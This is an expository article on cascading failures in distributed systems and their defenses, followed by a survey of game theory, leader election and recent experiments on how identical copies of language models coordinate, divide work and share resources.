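CSnake, the tool Qian and colleagues presented in 2026, starts from a program's code and its developers' existing tests. The main obstacle is the number of combinations of faults and tests. In version 3 of HDFS, a file storage system, CSnake can inject about 6,400 faults, and the developers supply about 4,400 tests. Trying every fault in every test would take up to 28 million runs, and trying every pair of faults in every test would take about 90 billion.

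CSnake injects one fault at a time and runs only some of the possible combinations of faults and tests. It might slow down a loop, make an operation fail with an error, or reverse the result of a status check. It then compares each run with a run of the same test without the fault. If a second fault appears only when CSnake injects the first, it records that the first can cause the second. Finally, it searches for cycles of these causal links. It joins two links only if the program reached the fault they share in a similar way in both tests.

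One of the cycles was in HBase, a database that divides its tables into regions and assigns them to servers. Three tests supplied the links:

1. CSnake slowed down region assignment in a test that created many tables, and some assignments failed with an error.
2. It injected that error into a test with three servers. HBase excluded the affected server from its load balancer, which needs at least three, so the balancer's status check failed.
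3. It made the status check fail in a longer test, and HBase kept repeating the assignments. In a busy cluster, this would add to the load that caused the first error.

No single test in HBase's collection met all the conditions for this failure.

CSnake found 15 new self-sustaining failures in five widely used systems, two of which were different versions of HDFS. Developers had confirmed five of the failures and fixed two. A simpler method, which injects one fault and checks whether it causes the same fault again within the same test, would have found only four of the 15.

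CSnake also raised many false alarms. It reported 121 groups of similar cycles, of which the researchers judged 17 to be real, including two that appeared in both versions of HDFS. When they allowed only one injected delay per cycle, the total fell to 54, of which 16 were real. Many of the false alarms described real competition for resources that developers already knew about and accepted, so whether an alarm counts as false is partly a matter of judgment.

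CSnake works only on programs that run on the Java virtual machine, and it can find only links that existing tests exercise. Even when it correctly identifies a cycle, it doesn't measure how large a shock the system can survive. Engineers who know about the cycle could estimate this with a queueing model.

RPCShield, another tool that analyzes code before release, had a much lower false-alarm rate of about 5% at Uber. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* reports that RPCShield found more than 3,800 risks in over 6,000 services, and that engineers fixed more than 1,300. These were individual risks, which are presumably easier to verify than whole cycles.

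### Retry budgets and circuit breakers

Most defenses limit load because, according to Google, overload is the most common cause of cascading failures. Brooker (2022) argues that backoff doesn't help in a long overload with many clients, because new clients keep arriving and have no signal that the others have backed off.

A retry budget limits retries to a share of normal traffic. The database described earlier can complete 300 requests a second. Its users send 280, and the client retries each failed request once. After a two-second pause, every request times out. The table shows the resulting load under different rules.

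| Rule | Requests a second | Effect on the queue |
|---|---|---|
| One retry for every failure | 560 | grows by 260 a second |
| Retries limited to 10% of new requests | 308 | grows by 8 a second |
| Retries only in proportion to successes | 280 | shrinks by 20 a second |
| Circuit breaker stops all requests | 0 | shrinks by 300 a second |

With a retry budget of 10%, 280 new requests can cause at most 28 retries. The total of 308 is still slightly more than the database can complete, so the budget alone doesn't end the failure. But it raises the stable threshold from 150 to about 273 requests a second, so operators need to turn away only about 3% of users instead of almost half. With this budget, a database that could complete 320 requests a second would recover by itself.

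The third rule is a token bucket that Brooker described, as quoted in *Fixing retries with token buckets and circuit breakers* (2022). Each success might add a tenth of a token, and each retry uses a whole one. When nothing succeeds, the tokens run out and retries stop, so the database recovers in about half a minute. The drawback is that clients also skip useful retries. If half of all requests fail at random, only about one failure in ten gets a retry, although a second attempt would often succeed.

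A retry budget can also be too large to have any effect. *Retry Budgets* (Oliver, 2016) describes the default in Twitter's networking library Finagle, which lets each client retry 20% of its requests plus at least ten a second. In the earlier fleet of a thousand web servers, each server sends only eight requests a second. Every server could therefore retry every request once without exceeding its budget, which would double the load on the database.

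Tavori, Bremler-Barr and colleagues (2025) found in *RetryGuard* that retries achieve little in a long overload. They tripled the traffic to a small application on AWS, and the application's database took almost 20 minutes to add enough capacity. With the default settings, clients made an average of 2.09 retries per request, and 19.8% of requests still failed. With RetryGuard, which turns retries off when failures persist, clients averaged 0.05 retries per request, and 18.8% of requests failed. The default settings cost about ten times as much as RetryGuard. But RetryGuard can misclassify a short disturbance as a long one. When the researchers made it react faster, the failure rate under normal load rose from 1.0% to 5.3%.

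A circuit breaker stops a client from sending requests to a service for a while when too many have failed. Mehan and Saluja (2026), in *Retry Amplification in Distributed Systems*, simulated a chain of five services in which many requests failed at the last three. About 55% of requests succeeded without retries, but only 42% did with up to three retries, even with backoff and jitter. Adding a circuit breaker brought the success rate back to within one percentage point of the rate without retries. The simulation also suggests that simple multiplication overestimates the load from retry storms. That calculation predicted ten times the normal load, but the peak was only 1.34 times, mainly because full queues rejected the excess.

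A circuit breaker can block requests that would have succeeded. In the database example, the queue would clear in about three seconds, but a breaker that stays open for 30 seconds would leave the database idle for the other 27. If two of a database's ten partitions fail, a breaker that opens at 10% errors also cuts off the eight that work. IEEE Computer Society adds that a breaker gives the system two modes of behavior, which makes it harder to test. Brooker (2022) reports in *Fixing retries with token buckets and circuit breakers* that some engineers therefore use breakers to stop only retries.

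Programmers may rarely use these defenses. Mehan and Saluja examined 113 retry settings in 23 open-source Python projects and found only one that used jitter. No project coordinated retries between services. Their search missed many hand-written retry loops, and projects in other languages may differ.

### Rejecting excess and outdated work

Load shedding protects a server from clients that send too many requests, whatever retry rules they follow. It stops the loop in which waiting requests slow the server down and make more requests wait, but some users get an error or a simpler answer. The server also needs a good measure of load. Google's *Handling Overload* warns that some requests need far more resources than others, so a limit on requests per second can be wrong even if engineers calculated it carefully.

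Overloaded services also need to coordinate which requests they reject. Suppose a page needs answers from four such services, and each rejects half of its requests at random. Only one page in 16 gets all four answers, and much of the work for the other 15 is wasted. If all four services reject requests for the same pages, half of the pages succeed. WeChat, a Chinese messaging service, used a system of this kind for five years, according to *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems*.

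A server can also discard requests that have waited too long, or keep its queue so short that none do. In the example from Isaacs and colleagues, the server can answer at most 50 waiting requests before they time out. Requests in the last 100 places of the queue of 150 would therefore be answered too late. The queue of 35 was only 15 places below the limit, so it would reject a few more requests than necessary during a short burst.

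Spare capacity makes all these measures less necessary, but it is expensive. For years, each of Uber's two regions could carry all the company's traffic, so about half the capacity was normally idle. *Uber's Failover Architecture* (2026) describes how Uber began to run less important work on the spare machines and to stop that work when a region failed. This saved money, but some critical services had come to depend on less important ones, so stopping the less important ones could have brought down the main business. Uber had to build tools to find these dependencies and prevent new ones.

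### Limiting the damage

Limiting how much capacity automation may remove breaks the loop in which each removal overloads the remaining machines. In the earlier fleet of 100 servers, removing all 30 slow ones overloaded the rest. If automation may remove only five, the fleet keeps the capacity of 82.5 full-speed servers, enough for its load of 80. The limit does harm when the 30 servers are dead rather than slow, because 25 of them stay in service and about a quarter of requests fail until an engineer steps in. More accurate health checks would reduce this problem, but *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) argues that better detection alone can't solve it, because different parts of a system have different information about what has failed.

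Cells can confine a failure to one part of a fleet, as they did for Kinesis in 2024. But each cell needs its own spare capacity, since a customer whose traffic suddenly triples may take up much of one cell even if it uses little of the whole fleet. Cells also run the same code, so they don't protect against a defect that reaches them all at once.

Staged release gives engineers time to stop such a defect, but only if the defect causes noticeable problems before the next stage. Data needs staged release as much as code does. Before its outage of June 2025, Google had released the faulty code in stages but not the data that later made it crash. Staged release also slows repairs. With ten groups and an hour between them, an urgent fix takes nine hours to reach the last group, which tempts engineers to skip the stages.

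### Safeguards that cause outages

Each new safeguard is another component that can interact with the rest. The AWS race of October 2025 involved several mechanisms that engineers had added for reliability. OpenAI's outage of December 2024 began with a monitoring service, and its incident of March 2026 began when a protective pause ended. A safeguard that works rarely leads to a public report, so such cases don't show that safeguards do more harm than good. Isaacs and colleagues, several of whom work at AWS, write that these mechanisms prevent or contain the vast majority of failures in the public cloud, though they give no figures.

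The outages that remain tend to require rare combinations of conditions, which are the hardest to test. Prediction tools help by searching more combinations than engineers could try by hand, but they cover only the faults and settings that someone has described or existing tests reach.

### Whether outages have become rarer or shorter

There is little evidence that better understanding has reduced the number of outages. In 2025, Farahbakhsh and colleagues reported that people in the industry were repeatedly concerned that metastable failures were becoming more common, but the report was based on conversations rather than a count of failures. Isaacs and colleagues concluded that year that progress in understanding these failures had not yet made services more resilient.

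AWS's summaries of its worst outages are too few to settle the question. It had published 15 by mid-2022 and 18 by the end of 2025. At the earlier rate, it would likely have added four or five in that time, so the drop to three could easily be chance. AWS also decides which outages deserve a summary, and its services grew during this period. The length of the outages shows no clear trend either, at about 17 hours in 2020, 7 in 2021, 7 in 2024 and 14 in 2025.

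## What identical agents can achieve by modeling one another

The programs in these outages acted without predicting what the other copies would do. A web server, for example, retried a request when 999 others were about to do the same. A more capable program might anticipate this and hold back. In mutual modeling, each agent predicts what the others will do and chooses its own action accordingly. Copies seem unusually well suited to this because each can predict the others by working out what it would do itself.

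How much modeling one another helps identical agents depends on the task. Identical reasoning makes it easier for copies to agree, such as when they must all choose the same database as the correct version of some data. It makes dividing work harder, such as when they have ten jobs to spread across ten machines and must all choose differently.

### Agreement without communication

The economist Thomas Schelling asked his students where and when they would go to meet a stranger in New York City without communicating. According to the American Economic Association, many chose noon under the clock at Grand Central Station. Noon's only advantage over one o'clock is that each person expects the other to choose it. Schelling called such an answer a focal point, a solution that stands out as the natural one without prior arrangement. He told the Richmond Fed that people who negotiate openly also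 need something to bring them to a common expectation.

Strangers in New York share a city and some general knowledge. Copies share much more, so whatever stands out to one should stand out to the rest. If they follow fixed rules and receive the same information, they always agree. If their choices are partly random, agreement is less certain. Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Scene*, a paper on teams of language models, give the chance that N copies all pick the same target when each picks target k with probability p_k:

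p_1^N + p_2^N + … + p_K^N

If ten copies each choose Grand Central with probability 0.9, the chance that all ten meet is only 35%. At 0.99 it is 90%.

### Superrationality

Agreement is harder when each agent has a private reason to do something else. Hofstadter (1985) describes a game he ran by letter with 20 people. Each player decided once whether to cooperate or defect, and the decision applied to that player's pairings with all 19 others. Two cooperators earned $3 each, and two defectors earned $1 each. If only one player in a pair defected, the defector earned $5 and the other nothing. Whatever the others did, a player earned more by defecting. But each player would earn $57 if all 20 cooperated, compared with only $19 if all 20 defected.

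Hofstadter argued that if reasoning alone settles the question, it must lead everyone to the same answer, just as two schoolchildren who correctly divide 507 by 13 will both get 39. The players would then either all cooperate and earn $57 each or all defect and earn $19 each, and everyone prefers $57. He calls people superrational if they reason this way and rely on one another to do so. Most of his players did not, and the fourteen who defected earned $43 each, while the six who cooperated earned $15 each.

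The usual objection is that one player's decision cannot change the letters that others have already sent, and a player who defects while the other 19 cooperate earns $95. Hofstadter replied that the objection assumes one player's logic has no connection to everyone else's. Philosophers still disagree about this even when the other player is an exact copy. According to *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022), they have only informally discussed agents that are similar but not identical. AI copies would often fit that description, since their contexts differ.

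Copies that all pursue the same result don't face this dilemma, but they do if each pursues only its own task, like the clients that retry "selfishly" in an overload.

Even superrational agents can fail if they have slight doubts about one another. In a game that Hofstadter credits to his friend Bob Wolf, 20 people each sit in front of a button. Anyone who pushes it gets $100. If nobody pushes, everyone gets $1,000, but if anyone does, those who held back get nothing. Suppose each of the other 19 holds back with probability q. Holding back then earns an average of 1,000 × q^19 dollars, which is more than $100 only if q is above about 0.886. With a thousand players, q would have to be above 0.997.

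A player who wavers slightly has to assume that the others are wavering too, which is a reason to waver more. Hofstadter calls this "reverberant doubt" and suspects that clever people are more prone to it. Identical agents would have less reason to doubt one another's logic. But each might still doubt that all the others had received the same instructions, and in a large fleet even a very small doubt could be enough to start the wavering.

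### Programs that read one another

Programs can replace some of this trust with a check, because one program can read another's text. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, analyzes a game in which each player submits a program that will cooperate or defect on the player's behalf. Suppose both submit this one:

If the other program is identical to this one, cooperate. Otherwise, defect.

Both programs then cooperate. If one player submits a different program to exploit the other, the comparison fails and the other player's program defects. Neither player can gain by switching alone, so the pair is what Tennenholtz calls a program equilibrium. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* traces the idea to work that predates his paper, by McAfee in 1984 and Howard in 1988.

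The check is fragile because two slightly different versions of this program will defect against each other, as Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) point out in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*. In a fleet, that could happen during every staged release, when old and new versions run side by side.

A more robust program simulates the other program and does whatever the simulation does. To keep two such programs from simulating each other forever, each has a small probability of cooperating immediately without running a simulation. If that probability is 5%, the chain averages 19 simulations. Two programs that behave alike then treat each other alike, even if their text differs. The method breaks down with three players because each program has to simulate two others. Each simulation then starts 1.9 more on average, so there would be about 600 simulations at the tenth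 level alone.

### Why identical processors cannot elect a leader

None of this helps copies that must choose differently. Hofstadter gives the example of two friends with the same taste in music and two concerts on the same evening. Each wants to attend the better concert and hear about the other one from her friend, whose judgment she trusts, but both prefer the same concert for the same reasons.

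Reasoning further ahead doesn't help identical agents choose different jobs because, as Yuan and colleagues put it, an agent that predicts a copy of itself recovers only its own reasoning. Suppose two copies have to divide jobs A and B, and A looks more attractive. Each copy predicts that the other will take A, so both take B. If each foresees this, both switch back to A. However many steps ahead they reason, both stop at the same step and choose the same job.

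In 1980 Dana Angluin proved a general version of this. The task was leader election, in which exactly one of several connected processors must declare itself the leader. The processors run the same program, have no names or numbers, and make no random choices. The proof is easiest to follow for a ring, where each processor exchanges messages with its two neighbors. Lecture notes from the University of Freiburg's *Leader Election* chapter go through it round by round:

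1. All the processors start in the same state.
2. Since they run the same program from the same state, they all send the same messages.
3. Each processor therefore receives the same messages as every other.
4. They all process these messages in the same way and enter the same new state.
5. The next round begins as the first one did, with all the processors in one state.

If any processor declares itself the leader, all of them do so in the same round. These processors cannot perform symmetry breaking, which means getting identical agents to act differently when a task requires it.

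The proof allows the processors to exchange as many messages as they like, so communication alone doesn't solve the problem. Perfectly matched copies would send the same messages at the same time. For example, two copies might both propose "I'll take A and you take B", both notice the conflict, and both offer to swap.

Real machines rarely stay identical, since messages arrive at slightly different times. But a program that relies on these differences isn't guaranteed to work, because the processors could still happen to run in step. The result also depends on the shape of the network. In a star, the central processor has more neighbors than the others and can become the leader.

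Fleets usually break symmetry from outside, with mechanisms such as Facebook's leases or the lock that AWS's Enactors had to obtain.

### What randomness adds

Copies can break symmetry themselves if each makes its own random choices. In Hofstadter's "Platonia dilemma", 20 people may each send a telegram, and a sender wins a prize only if nobody else sends one. If all 20 reason alike and choose without randomizing, either everyone sends a telegram or nobody does, and nobody wins. They do best if each sends one with probability 1/20. The chance of exactly one telegram is then 0.95^19, or about 38%. If n people each send one with probability 1/n, the chance stays above 36% however large n is.

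Processors do better at choosing a leader when they can try again. In *Symmetry Breaking in Distributed Networks*, Itai and Rodeh describe a method that works in phases for processors arranged in a ring. In each phase, each of the *a* processors still in the running becomes a candidate with probability 1/*a*. Each candidate sends a token around the ring so that every processor can count the candidates. A lone candidate becomes the leader. If there are several, only they enter the next phase, and if there are none, the processors repeat the phase. The method takes fewer than three phases on average for a ring of any size, and about 2.44 for a large ring.

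The processors need to know the size of the ring to be sure of electing only one leader. *Notes on Theory of Distributed Systems* (2020) explains that without this knowledge, matching processors in the two halves of a ring of 20 could happen to make the same random choices, and each half could elect its own leader. Randomness also helps less when communication is poor. *Beyond 2-Edge-Connectivity* (2025) studies processors that can detect messages but not read them. On some symmetric networks, no method that is certain to finish lets these processors elect a single leader more than half the time.

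Dividing a list of jobs is harder than choosing one leader. Suppose N copies each pick one of K targets, without communicating, and all must pick different ones. Yuan and colleagues prove that the copies do best by making every target equally likely. The first copy can take any target, the second avoids it with probability 1 − 1/K, the third avoids both with probability 1 − 2/K, and so on. The chance that all N differ is therefore at most

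(1 − 1/K) × (1 − 2/K) × … × (1 − (N − 1)/K)

This limit applies to any copies that choose independently using the same probabilities, however intelligent they are. For ten copies, it gives these results:

| Targets | Best chance that all ten copies differ |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.036% |
| 20 | 6.5% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 1,000 | 96% |

The number of targets needed for an even chance of avoiding every collision grows roughly with the square of the number of copies. A thousand copies would need about 720,000 targets.

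Collisions matter less if the copies can detect them and try again. If ten copies choose among ten jobs at random, almost four on average get a job to themselves in the first round. If the others keep choosing among the remaining jobs, every copy has its own job after about five rounds. Jitter works on the same principle.

### Sharing capacity

Often the copies don't all have to differ, as long as not too many do the same thing. Suppose 10,000 copies would like to use a resource that has room for 6,000. If each uses it with probability 0.58, the average number of users is 5,800. The standard deviation, which measures the typical size of random variation, is

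√(10,000 × 0.58 × 0.42) ≈ 49

The limit of 6,000 is about four standard deviations above the average, so overload happens only about once in 40,000 tries. This margin leaves about 3% of the capacity unused.

A larger fleet can keep overload rare while leaving a smaller share of capacity unused. If 100 copies shared a resource with room for 60 and each used it with probability 0.58, the resource would be overloaded about 30% of the time. To make overload as rare as in the large fleet, the copies would have to lower the probability to about 0.4, which would leave a third of the capacity unused.

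This works only if the copies know how many of them there are and what the resource's capacity is. Their random choices must also be independent. Most programs get random numbers from a formula that starts from a value called a seed, and copies that start from the same seed draw the same numbers. Either all 10,000 would then use the resource or none would.

### Serial numbers and an agreed rule

If ten copies each pick one of ten jobs at random, the chance that they pick ten different jobs is about one in 2,800. If the copies are numbered from 1 to 10 and each takes the job with its own number, they succeed every time. Numbering also solves the capacity problem without wasting capacity. The resource can admit copies 1 to 6,000 in the first period, then the next 6,000 in order, starting again from copy 1 after copy 10,000. Each copy then gets in during three of every five periods.

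The agents can choose a leader just as easily. In one method from *Notes on Theory of Distributed Systems*, each processor in a ring sends its number clockwise and passes on only numbers larger than its own. Only the largest number gets all the way around, and the processor that receives its own number back becomes the leader.

Copies without numbers can draw them at random from a huge range. If 10,000 copies each draw a 64-bit number, the chance that at least two match is about three in a trillion. The copies must still exchange their numbers to determine their ranking.

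Tennenholtz proves that players who all submit the same program can reach any outcome that gives each player at least as much as it could secure if the others tried to punish it. These outcomes often require the players to act differently, so his program looks up each player's index number to determine how that player acts.

Serial numbers help identical copies divide up jobs only if all the copies choose the same rule for using them. Identical reasoning makes it harder for the copies to choose different jobs, but it makes it easier for them to agree on a rule. "Lowest number takes the first job" is a focal point in Schelling's sense. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, he suggested that social roles, like meeting places, are stable partly because everyone expects everyone else to recognize them.

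A role's name may not be enough, though. If one copy is "Leader" and the other "Follower", the names don't determine who should take job A. Yuan and colleagues propose that each copy use what they can all see to work out how to divide the jobs among the whole team, and then take the part assigned to its own role.

### Forecasts that defeat themselves

Some tasks repeat, so copies can try to learn from past results. *Inductive Reasoning and Bounded Rationality* (Arthur, 1994) describes 100 people who decide each week whether to go to El Farol, a bar in Santa Fe. The evening is enjoyable only if fewer than 60 come, so each person goes if he expects fewer than 60. The 100 people can't consult each other and know only how many came in previous weeks.

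Suppose each of 100 people goes to a bar only if they expect fewer than 60 people there. If everyone makes the same forecast, it will be wrong. A forecast of 35 sends all 100 to the bar, and a forecast of 80 keeps everyone at home. If they all expect the same attendance as last week, which was 35, the following weeks bring 100 people, then none, then 100 again. Attendance averages 50, but the bar is always either overcrowded or empty. A more sophisticated forecast doesn't help if everyone shares it, because any definite prediction below 60 brings 100 people and any above 60 brings none.

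In Arthur's computer experiments, each person had a different random selection of forecasting rules, such as "the same as two weeks ago" or "the average of the last four weeks", and followed whichever had been most accurate. Attendance kept fluctuating, but its average always settled at 60. At any time, about 40% of the rules in use predicted more than 60 people and 60% predicted fewer. The differences between their rules kept the people in the model from all making the same choice, as dice do in the Platonia dilemma, even though no one chose at random during the experiment.

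Arthur left readers to consider what would happen if everyone had the same set of rules. They would all see the same past attendance, rank the rules in the same order, and follow the same one, so the bar would always be full or empty. A fleet can behave the same way if a thousand clients read the same report on which of two servers is less busy and all move to that one.

According to Arthur's *The El Farol Bar Problem*, Challet and Zhang generalized the problem as the minority game in 1997. An odd number of players repeatedly choose between two sides, and those on the less popular side win. With 101 players, at most 50 can win. If all choose the same side, nobody wins, but if each flips a coin, about 46 win on average. Independent random choices therefore provide most of the benefit, and better prediction can add at most a few more winners on average.

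Learning doesn't reliably make identical agents vary their behavior in the ways coordination requires. In *The Coordination Gap*, Papadopoulos, Freire and colleagues (2026) simulated groups of two to ten agents that competed repeatedly for one resource and all used the same simple learning method. The agents' total rewards often looked fair, but they did worse than agents that acted at random on every measure of turn-taking. More capable agents might do better.

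### What a shared signal buys

When agents choose randomly and separately, they waste some opportunities because no agent knows what the others chose. They can avoid this by using a shared signal. Suppose two copies of an agent choose between two jobs. One job is worth 3 and the other is worth 2, but if both copies choose the same job, neither gets anything.

Without a signal or serial numbers, each copy could choose the better job with probability 0.6. Neither could then gain by changing only its own probability. They choose different jobs 48% of the time and earn 1.2 each on average. If they instead reason superrationally, looking for the probability that works best when both use it, they settle on 0.5, which raises the average only to 1.25.

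Now suppose a device flips a coin and tells one copy to take the better job and the other the worse one, like a traffic light that shows green to one road and red to the other. The copies always choose different jobs and earn 2.5 each on average. The copy with the worse job has no reason to disobey, since it would earn nothing if it also took the better one. Game theorists call this a correlated equilibrium. Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) note in *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* that it can yield higher payoffs than independent choices.

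The signal must distinguish between the copies. If two unnumbered copies both receive the broadcast "heads", they draw the same conclusion and collide as before. If they are numbered, the broadcast is enough, because they can agree that copy 1 takes the better job on heads and copy 2 takes it on tails. The numbers alone would prevent collisions, and the coin makes the division fair.

Shared randomness also helps programs that simulate one another. Cooper and colleagues let all the programs read the same random sequence, which determines how many levels of simulation they run, so the branches all end together. These programs can then reach any outcome that is better for every player than being punished by the others. Without the shared sequence, programs that rely on simulation cannot reach some of those outcomes.

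### The limits of knowing the rules

AI copies would have identifying numbers, and they could send messages and agree on conventions in advance. These advantages solve every puzzle in which the copies know the situation and have time to prepare. However, if each copy tells every other what it plans to do, the number of messages grows much faster than the fleet. A convention may also fail in circumstances that nobody foresaw. For example, the rule that each copy takes the job with its own number fails when one job needs two copies. Capable copies could work out a better rule on the spot, and since they reason alike, they might well arrive at the same one.

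An agent that knows an identical copy's rules can calculate what the copy will do in any given state, but it may not know what state the copy is in, because the two can have different information. In AWS's 2025 outage, three Enactors ran the same code, but a delayed one acted without taking account of a newer plan that another had already applied.

Suppose ten numbered copies divide ten jobs by number, and copy 3 crashes. Under their shared rule, the surviving copies close the gap, so copy 4 takes job 3, copy 5 takes job 4, and so on, leaving job 10 for later. If copy 5 has been notified of the crash but copy 4 has not, both take job 4 and no copy does job 3. Both followed the rule, and each could have predicted the other perfectly given the other's information.

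Confirmation messages reduce this problem but take time. In the ring election, a processor that has received a large number cannot determine whether a larger one is still coming. The leader can resolve this by sending an announcement around the ring, but that doubles the time the election takes.

*Revisiting the Role of Coverings in Anonymous Networks* (2021) cites a classic proof that when messages can be delayed indefinitely, processors that follow fixed rules cannot be certain of reaching agreement if even one of them might crash. The others cannot distinguish a crashed processor from a slow one, even if they have a copy of its program.

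## Tests with copies of the same language model

Angluin's proof covers processors that run in step and make no random choices. Copies of a language model can behave differently from one another because the model normally picks its words partly at random, and a small difference in its instructions can change its answer. These differences might let copies divide work where identical processors can't. Copies might also be better than different models at tasks that require agreement. Researchers have tested both ideas, mostly with small groups and simple games.

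### Matching and differing

Sinishaw and colleagues had 13 language models play about 53,000 games with copies of themselves. They gave each copy a table of payoffs, told it to maximize its own reward, and told it that the other players ran the same model. The copy then gave a probability for each possible action. The copies could not communicate, and each game lasted one round.

A score of 0 means the copies together earned what they would in a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing only its own choice. A score of 1 is the best joint outcome and −1 is the worst.

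Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash got a perfect score in five of the seven kinds of two-player game. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna scored at least 0.86 in four kinds and between 0.47 and 0.60 in the other three, which included the prisoner's dilemma, a two-player version of Hofstadter's game. The other 11 were small open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Some of these came close to the commercial models when both players gained from making the same choice, but three versions of Google's Gemma scored below −0.5 when the players had to make different choices.

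The earlier example of two jobs worth 3 and 2 shows how poor such a score is. If each copy takes the better job with probability 0.9, the copies choose different jobs only 18% of the time and score about −0.6. If each tosses a coin, they score about 0.04, the highest score possible in this game when copies choose separately with the same probabilities.

GPT-5.6 Luna, a commercial model, scored at least 0.86 in the games where players had to differ. With two actions and no reward for matching, identical players can't score above 0.5, however unequal the payoffs are, so the copies probably had some way to tell themselves apart. Sinishaw and colleagues write that the players had no index to break the tie, but they also write that they queried the copies "as Players 1 and 2". They don't print the prompts. If each copy could see its player number, or whether its payoffs were in the rows or the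 columns of the table, it had a label that could break the tie. The high scores would then be evidence that the commercial models can use such a label, which the Gemma models mostly failed to do.

In further games, two teams of two or three agents played each other. When agents had two possible actions, two of the open-weight models did at least as well as the equilibrium in most kinds of game, but with three actions almost every model did worse than the equilibrium in almost every kind. The researchers left the two commercial models out of the team games because of the cost, so it is unclear whether those models, which succeeded with one partner, would also succeed with several.

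### Dividing and sharing targets

Yuan and colleagues tested what copies need to divide work. Two copies of Qwen3.5-35B, an open-weight model, had to take eight targets, such as colored balls, within ten steps without exchanging messages. Their prompts differed only in one line, which called one copy the Leader and the other the Follower. A copy could take a competitive target only if the other chose something else in that step, while a cooperative target required both to choose it in the same step.

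The table shows how often the copies took all eight targets under three ways of reasoning.

| Method | Competitive | Cooperative | Both types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the most useful action | 41% | 97% | 57% |
| Predict the partner and respond | 73% | 87% | 54% |
| Derive a division of labor from the scene | 99% | 100% | 99% |

In the third method, which the researchers proposed, copies work out one division of labor for the whole team, starting with whether each target needs one agent or both. This raised the average success rate to 99.6%, from 71.1% when copies predicted each other.

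Copies predicted their partner's choice correctly more than 90% of the time when they had to choose the same target and hardly needed the prediction, but only about 30% of the time when they had to choose different ones. Seeing the partner's earlier moves didn't help. As in the earlier example of jobs A and B, the partner was also responding to a prediction.

Two simple programs that picked at random from the remaining competitive targets would take all eight within ten steps about 98% of the time, compared with 73% for prediction. The researchers' method did about as well as random picking on these targets. Its advantage is that the copies can recognize which kind of task they face, whereas random picking would almost never complete the cooperative task.

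Yuan and colleagues also kept this method fixed and changed only the labels. They first set the model's temperature, which controls how random its output is, to zero. With identical descriptions, the copies completed the competitive task in 0.7% of episodes. Calling them "A0" and "A1" raised this to 92.7%, and the labels "Leader" and "Follower" raised it to 100%. In the cooperative task, they succeeded every time, with or without labels.

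A higher temperature was a poor substitute for labels, as unlabeled copies completed only 11% of the competitive episodes at the highest setting tested. A language model's choices vary around strong preferences, so two copies collide far more often than two programs that pick evenly among the targets. Labels were not enough by themselves either, since a Leader and a Follower that used ordinary reasoning completed no competitive episodes at temperature zero.

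Showing copies the same list in different orders can also separate them. When one copy saw the targets in reverse, success with the simplest method rose from 41% to 95% on the competitive task and fell from 97% to zero on the cooperative one, because each copy tended to start at the top of its own list. An operator could do this easily, but would first need to work out which kind of task the copies face.

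The researchers designed both the winning method and the test, and the method's instructions name the kinds of task in the test. The method also did well in two existing tests. In one of them, which involves cooking in a shared kitchen, it produced about 18% more dishes than prediction, a smaller lead than in the researchers' own test.

### When copies wrongly assume that they agree

Copies with no agreed convention may still coordinate if the same one seems natural to all of them. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* with a game called Cat & Dog. Alice sees either a cat or a dog, and Bob, on the other side of a wall, has to guess which it is. A correct guess earns the pair 10 points and a wrong one loses them 10. Alice can turn on a light that Bob can see, which uses no points, or give up 5 points to remove the wall. Either player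 can also quit, which earns a point or less.

Removing the wall earns 5 points for certain. The light can earn 10, but only if both players attach the same meaning to it. If Bob reads it correctly with probability q, it earns an average of

20q − 10

points, which is more than 5 only if q is above 0.75. Strangers should therefore remove the wall. Copies could do better if they reliably chose the same code, and one model did. Gemini 3 Pro always turned the light on for a cat, so it coordinated well with itself.

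GPT-5.2 normally removed the wall in about 75% of games. When the researchers told it that its partner was an identical copy, it did so in only about 5%. Instead, it turned the light on for both cats and dogs, so Bob could not tell from the light which animal it was. Other models also removed the wall less often after learning that their partner was a copy. They behaved as though a natural code existed, but separate runs of the same model did not agree on one.

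In a variant of the test, each model wrote a program that played both parts, and the researchers then paired programs from separate runs. Many programs used alphabetical order, which matched "off" with "cat" and "on" with "dog". But some of the models put "on" first, as in "on or off", and matched it with "cat". As a result, programs that worked perfectly with themselves often failed together, even when the same model had written both.

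Other programs treated "off" and "on" as 0 and 1, which again matches "off" with "cat". Each rule is sensible, and nothing in the game favors one over another. Even alphabetical order depends on the language: in German, "Hund" (dog) comes before "Katze" (cat).

Copies that reason in the same style can still reach different answers when several are equally good, which counts against the hope that capable copies would work out the same new rule on the spot. Hayler and colleagues had two models, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.2, each play nine games with copies of itself. In seven games, the failure rates ranged from 4% to 53%. The copies did well in a game where two agents meet in a narrow tunnel and one has to let the other through.

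The copies did better when they played the signaling game repeatedly. In a ten-round version, where they could learn from earlier rounds, they averaged 83 to 96 points out of a possible 100.

The researchers then added a general instruction to avoid arbitrary conventions. In Cat & Dog, both models always removed the wall after this change. But in the ten-round version they also took the safe option every time and earned only 50 points. In another game, two agents had to cross a bridge that collapsed if both stayed on it too long. The instruction raised Grok's failure rate there from 14% to 30%, because each copy waited for the other to go first.

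Stronger reasoning did not reliably help either. With more time to reason, Claude Opus 5 went from never removing the wall to removing it in 74% of games, but GPT-5.6 Sol removed it in only 11%. In these runs the models were not told whether their partner was a copy, so removing the wall was the safe choice.

### Shared resources

In the El Farol game, agents try to limit how many of them use a resource at once. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (Mori and Johnson, 2026) tested groups of three or four language-model agents on this game for up to 100 rounds. When four agents shared a resource with room for two, groups of larger models overloaded it in 72.5% of rounds and groups of smaller models in 53.8%. Agents deciding by coin toss would have overloaded it in 31.25% of rounds.

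Mori and Johnson suggest that smarter agents reason more alike and therefore act together, but their evidence for this is weak. They acknowledge that the two sets of groups may have differed in more than model size, including in the personalities written into many agents' prompts. The models were old and came from three companies, and the agents did not know that the other players were also AI.

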